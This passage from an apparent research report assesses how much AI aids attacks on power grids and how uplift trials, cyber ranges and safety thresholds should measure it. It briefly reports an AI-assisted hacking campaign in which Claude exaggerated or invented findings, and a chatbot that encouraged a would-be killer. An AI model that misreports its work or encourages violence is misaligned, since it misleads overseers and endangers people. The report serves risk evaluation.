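An attacker who hands most of the work to an AI system doesn't have to learn how to do it. The system replaces the skill and labour of other people, and calling this "knowledge" would make the word so broad that the premise could not be false. In the same campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up, so people still had to check its work, as GAO's investigators did.

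Help with correcting mistakes could matter most for the practical skill that beginners lack, but it has the least evidence behind it. The customer-support study gives some support to the idea that AI can stand in for an experienced colleague, since the assistant passed on some of what the best workers did. But those workers were typing, so the assistant could read the whole conversation. Someone doing dangerous manual work has to notice and describe what is going wrong before a chatbot can help, and beginners are often bad at noticing.

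Experiments show that chatbots can shift people's opinions in either direction, and in the Windsor Castle case a companion chatbot encouraged a would-be killer. Neither is evidence that AI has led anyone to attack a grid.

In the table, *direct* evidence comes from real attackers or from tests of attack planning or hacking, and *indirect* evidence comes from other people or other tasks. Direct evidence can show that AI gave a kind of help without showing that the help added anything to the baseline.

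| Kind of help | Bottleneck it touches | Main evidence | Direct, indirect or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Knowledge | GAO's test; Las Vegas and Palm Springs | Direct, but with no comparison to a search engine |
| Combining facts | Knowledge; also attempts per person, by saving time | GAO's test | Direct, but nobody timed the work without AI |
| Correcting mistakes | Knowledge, especially practical skill | Customer-support study | Indirect |
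| Replacing accomplices | Coordination | Extortion and spying campaigns that Anthropic reported | Direct for computer crime, absent for physical attacks |
| Encouragement | Motivation | Persuasion experiments; Windsor Castle | Direct in a single case, otherwise indirect; absent for grids |
| Autonomous computer work | Knowledge and coordination | Simulated networks; the spying campaign | Direct for break-ins, absent for real blackouts |

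## What uplift evaluations should measure

Most of the direct evidence that AI helps attackers lacks a comparison group. Uplift evaluations, which test how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, should include one. Companies and governments use at least five kinds of test for this purpose, but only some of them measure uplift.

### Five kinds of test

*Refusal tests* count how many harmful requests a model answers. They measure safeguards, which reduce what AI would otherwise add to the factors in the harm formula but are not a factor themselves. Murray and colleagues deliberately leave safeguards out of their risk models because they assume determined attackers can get around them or find a model without any.

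*Knowledge benchmarks* test a model's raw ability, so they don't directly measure any factor. A low score is some evidence that the model can't improve an attacker's chance of success much, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can.

In an *expert review*, specialists judge whether a plan would work if someone carried it out competently. This measures uplift only if another group writes plans without AI for comparison. The Government Accountability Office's test had no such group, but a 2024 RAND study of biological attacks did. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for danger thresholds that all AI companies could share, reports that the RAND study found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without AI.

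Randomised trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so any difference between the groups beyond what luck would produce is due to the AI. They mainly measure the chance of success, but they can also record how long people take and how many attempts they make. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison, and dropping the name "uplift study" because it implies that AI will help.

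On a *cyber range*, the model usually attacks a simulated network by itself. This measures how likely the attack is to succeed technically and the price of a run, which affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. But the result depends heavily on how much computing the testers pay for. Anterola and colleagues report that performance on one range improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A failed run is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state their budget.

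| Design | Factor it mainly measures | Compares people with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | None; how much of AI's help gets through | No |
| Knowledge benchmark | None directly | Rarely |
| Expert review of plans | Chance of success, if someone carries out the plan well | Sometimes |
| Randomised trial | Chance of success; sometimes attempts | Yes |
| Cyber range | Chance of success; cost, which affects attempts | Rarely |

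These designs don't normally measure how many people are willing to attack or how likely the authorities are to stop them. Those factors may matter most for low-tech attacks on grids.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

There is no public trial of AI's help with physical sabotage. The closest substitute comes from biology, where researchers at the organisation Active Site and their partners tested whether AI's knowledge turns into practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

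The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

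Three of the tasks formed the main sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

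The gains were much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A test of that kind would have poorly predicted the laboratory results.

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that AI supplies information but not the skill to use it. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what text has to describe. But the task that experts expected to be hard without a mentor was fairly easy, with 55.3% succeeding without AI and 68.8% with it. AI users had more trouble with a task that required them to choose the right materials, because the models often gave wrong answers and novices could not easily tell.

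Part of the gap between having information and carrying out the task was a shortage of correct information. Better models could close that part without improving anyone's manual skills. The trial suggests that mid-2025 AI would have given a beginner modest practical help with a physical attack on a grid, but its tasks were very different from such an attack and the uncertainty is large.

The trial's models are also dated. Hong and colleagues published the trial six months after the last session, and by December 2026 most of the models were about a year and a half old. Such delays are normal for randomised trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Research teams could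 shorten the delay by keeping a tested protocol and a pool of volunteers ready for each new generation of models.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

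Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). If *a* and *b* are the two success rates and *m* is their average, the number of people in each group has to be about

**[1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²**

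With *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.075, the part in square brackets is about 1.042. Its square is 1.086, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 435 people per group. The trial would need 870 people in total, more than five times as many as the biology trial had. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80%, also a doubling, would take 23 people per group.

This is a problem for anyone worried about large attacks, because AI could multiply the success rate most on tasks where nearly everyone now fails, and trials of those tasks need the most people. A trial of an easy task needs fewer people, but the success rate has less room to rise, at most by a factor of 1.6 for Rosenthal's group.

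Researchers can learn more from a small trial if they record how far participants get as well as whether they finish. In the biology trial, the step-by-step results were the clearest sign that AI helped. Someone who gets two-thirds of the way through an attack may still do no harm, so measuring progress gives a useful early warning but can't replace measuring success.

### Three attempts to connect tests to harm

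In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the most expensive stages of a cyberattack, because AI could change an attacker's costs most by making those stages cheaper. They analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. Ten Google security experts then estimated how many working days and how much money it would take to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

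On average, preparing software and other tools accounted for 36% of the cost of an attack, and studying the target accounted for 19%. If AI made both stages free, an attack would cost about 45% as much, and the same budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many attacks. AI could therefore substantially increase the number of attacks even if it didn't improve their success rate.

The weakest assumption is that cost holds attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources, but easing some other constraint might raise expected harm more. Their estimates are for a typical Google security expert, who already has the skill and can trust colleagues. Amateurs may be unable to hire such a person at any price, and a state may hold back only because it fears retaliation. The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so they provide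 little evidence about the stages where other attackers gave up.

In their December 2025 models, Murray and colleagues distinguish *volume uplift*, the increase in total attempts (the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes), from *efficacy uplift*, the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. They also look for *target uplift*, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. The models use historical data on attacks without AI, scores on two hacking benchmarks, and judgements about what a given score would mean for real attackers.

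They estimated that the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of nine scenarios. Two scenarios involved sabotage of infrastructure by highly skilled groups. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, while the number of successful attacks grew less. If that is right, a test that measures only success would miss much of attackers' growing interest in large facilities.

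Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, including both infrastructure scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values. The AI model also assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. The infrastructure results could be too low by a similar factor. The scenario models also don't account for defenders improving their own methods in response, which would lower the estimates.

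Murray and colleagues point out that a ratio is no use if beginners currently never try to attack a certain kind of target, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. No amateur is publicly known to have caused a blackout like Ukraine's by hacking, so for that kind of attack an evaluation should estimate how many successes AI adds rather than how many times it multiplies them.

In a July 2026 proposal, Anterola and colleagues convert different companies' thresholds into dollars of expected yearly harm. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For disruption of critical infrastructure, they assume 60 attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $3 billion of harm per success, or $18 billion a year.

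They then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. The total is $67.9 billion a year, mostly from fraud and ordinary malware. Infrastructure disruption accounts for only about $0.01 billion of this. For disruption, they assume AI adds 2% more attempts, or 1.2 a year, and that 0.2% of the added attempts succeed. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.002 and by $3 billion gives $7.2 million, which they round up to $0.01 billion.

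That small number is almost entirely a result of the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues reason that AI mostly draws in less skilled people, who nearly always fail, and does little for experienced state hackers. If the added attempts succeeded as often as existing ones, the harm would be $360 million, 50 times as much. If AI instead raised the success rate of the existing 60 attempts from 10% to 15%, it would add $9 billion in harm. Anterola and colleagues say that they chose the values themselves and adjusted the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion. Their baseline of six successful $3 billion disruptions a year is also hard to reconcile with the grid record, though critical infrastructure includes much more than power grids.

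Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards is a model completing a 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They require the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger. But the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would still set it off. A minimum rate, such as 5%, would avoid this, although companies would argue about the number.

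Rodriguez et al. and Murray et al. consider only cyberattacks. Anterola et al. also apply their method to biological attacks, but find too little evidence to estimate the harm. Nobody appears to have published a comparable model for physical attacks on grids, although the public record of those attacks is longer than that of cyberattacks on grids.

### Designing a test around the grid record

For a realistic baseline, the control group should have the help that attackers already use, including search engines, videos and forums. A third group could have a human adviser, because for people like the Baltimore plotters the alternative to a chatbot may be another person.

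Keeping AI out of the control group is difficult but possible for a while. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on participants' devices and the network. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had used AI to help with the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Participants should resemble the people who attack grids more closely than students at Boston-area universities do. For low-tech attacks, researchers should recruit adults of various ages with no technical training, and perhaps a separate group with some practical trade experience. Researchers can't recruit state hackers for a realistic trial, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, so evidence about them must come from cyber ranges, past attacks and expert judgement.

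A good trial would also let people decide whether to start, when to give up and whether to try again. In the biology trial, participants could make unlimited attempts, and the researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. They were right to do so, because an analysis of only those who persist would miss AI's effect on persistence. A trial designed this way would also provide evidence that the grid record lacks about people who wanted to do something, could not work out how, and stopped.

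Evaluations should measure the chance of detection separately, because getting caught more often can cancel out a higher success rate. In a physical trial, a separate team could act as investigators and use participants' ordinary records to try to identify who was doing the task. On a cyber range, a team could defend the network while the model attacks. To avoid teaching evasion, researchers could publish the detection rate but keep the reasons for detection confidential.

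Finally, evaluators should report physical and cyber results separately. If AI raised success by a factor of 1.4 in physical work and by a factor of 50 in computer intrusion, an average would mislead both the people who guard substations and those who protect networks.

### What nobody can test directly

Motivation may matter most for low-tech attacks, but no ethics board would let researchers test it directly by trying to make people more willing to attack a grid. Researchers can instead measure things that might contribute to willingness, such as whether AI makes people more confident than their performance justifies, or whether it keeps them working on a tedious but lawful project they would otherwise abandon.

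In the biology trial, AI users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Trying to do the work seems to have made users more realistic. Someone who only plans an attack with a chatbot doesn't get that correction, so tests that end with a plan may miss an important reason people give up.

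Paid volunteers in a trial don't risk prison and aren't acting out of hatred. The trial can therefore measure how AI changes what willing people do, but not how many people in a country are willing to attack the grid. Researchers would need to combine its results with other evidence on willingness.

The other objection is that a trial of grid attacks would train its participants and might produce a guide for everyone else. This is a good reason not to run one. Researchers can instead use harmless proxy tasks that require similar abilities, such as repairing an unfamiliar household machine, finding a fault on a low-voltage training board, or organising several strangers to finish a project on time. The biology trial also used a stand-in, and outside experts reviewed its ethical risks and authorised publication.

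Before using a proxy task, researchers should check that experienced tradespeople do much better at it than beginners, and that beginners improve with supervised practice. If not, the task probably doesn't depend on practical skill, and researchers will learn little about substations from the result. Even a well-chosen proxy leaves out fear, secrecy and the possibility of serious injury, all of which may stop real attackers.

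Court records could supply some of what uplift trials leave out. Police could note in every case whether they looked for AI use, what the suspect asked, and whether the suspect had already found the same information elsewhere. Recording that they found no AI use would be as valuable as recording that they did, because when a record doesn't mention AI, nobody can currently tell whether police found nothing or never looked. The records would still cover only people who were caught, so they might exaggerate how often attackers make obvious mistakes.

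Incident reports cover more attacks, but modest changes are hard to detect in a small count. If there are about 35 serious attacks a year, chance alone can move the count by about a dozen (twice the square root of 35). The real variation is probably greater because one group can carry out several attacks. A doubling would stand out, but a 25% increase would not, even if reporting rules stayed the same.

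### Whether such an attack would count

AI-assisted physical attacks on a grid fall largely outside AI companies' own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared the mid-2026 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main categories were biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A hacking attack on a grid could come under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds. Anthropic had removed its unfinished cyber category in February, so it had no such threshold, but it still tested for cyber abilities. None of these thresholds covers helping someone damage a substation by ordinary means.

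*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 companies and found that their safety policies tend to concentrate on a few predefined dangers, and that most score close to zero on commitments to look for unfamiliar ones. For a burglary that blacks out a town for a few hours, companies can reasonably reply that these policies are meant for catastrophes and that their usage rules already forbid help with sabotage. But usage rules don't require anyone to measure uplift, so a company could miss a large increase in small attacks.

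Under California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A person's attack on a substation using a chatbot's advice meets none of these conditions on the model's actions, however much harm it causes. A cyberattack by an AI agent under a hacker's close supervision might not meet them either.

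Anterola and colleagues give the same harm figures for New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers modelled its final version largely on California's law, so a physical grid attack probably doesn't count there either. Both laws let companies largely choose what to test. In California, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own safety policy, but this doesn't require it to address physical attacks if the policy makes no commitment to do so. Incident reports under these laws are therefore unlikely to reveal much about AI's role in low-tech sabotage.

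No grid attack described here is known to have reached either harm threshold. Metcalf cost about $15 million to repair and Moore County $4.55 million, and officials attributed one death to the Moore County outage. The highest published damage estimate is up to €70 million for the Adlershof attack in Berlin, less than a tenth of California's $1 billion threshold. Berlin's January 2026 blackout has no comparable estimate, but it would have had to cost about $185 to $530 per customer-hour to reach that threshold. That is very unlikely because about 95% of the customers were households. Much of the cost would also have been lost business rather than property damage.

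Because both thresholds apply to single incidents, they are also a poor way to detect harm from an increase in the number of attacks. If AI led to 100 more attacks as costly as Metcalf, repairs would cost $1.5 billion in total, but no single attack would come close to the legal threshold.
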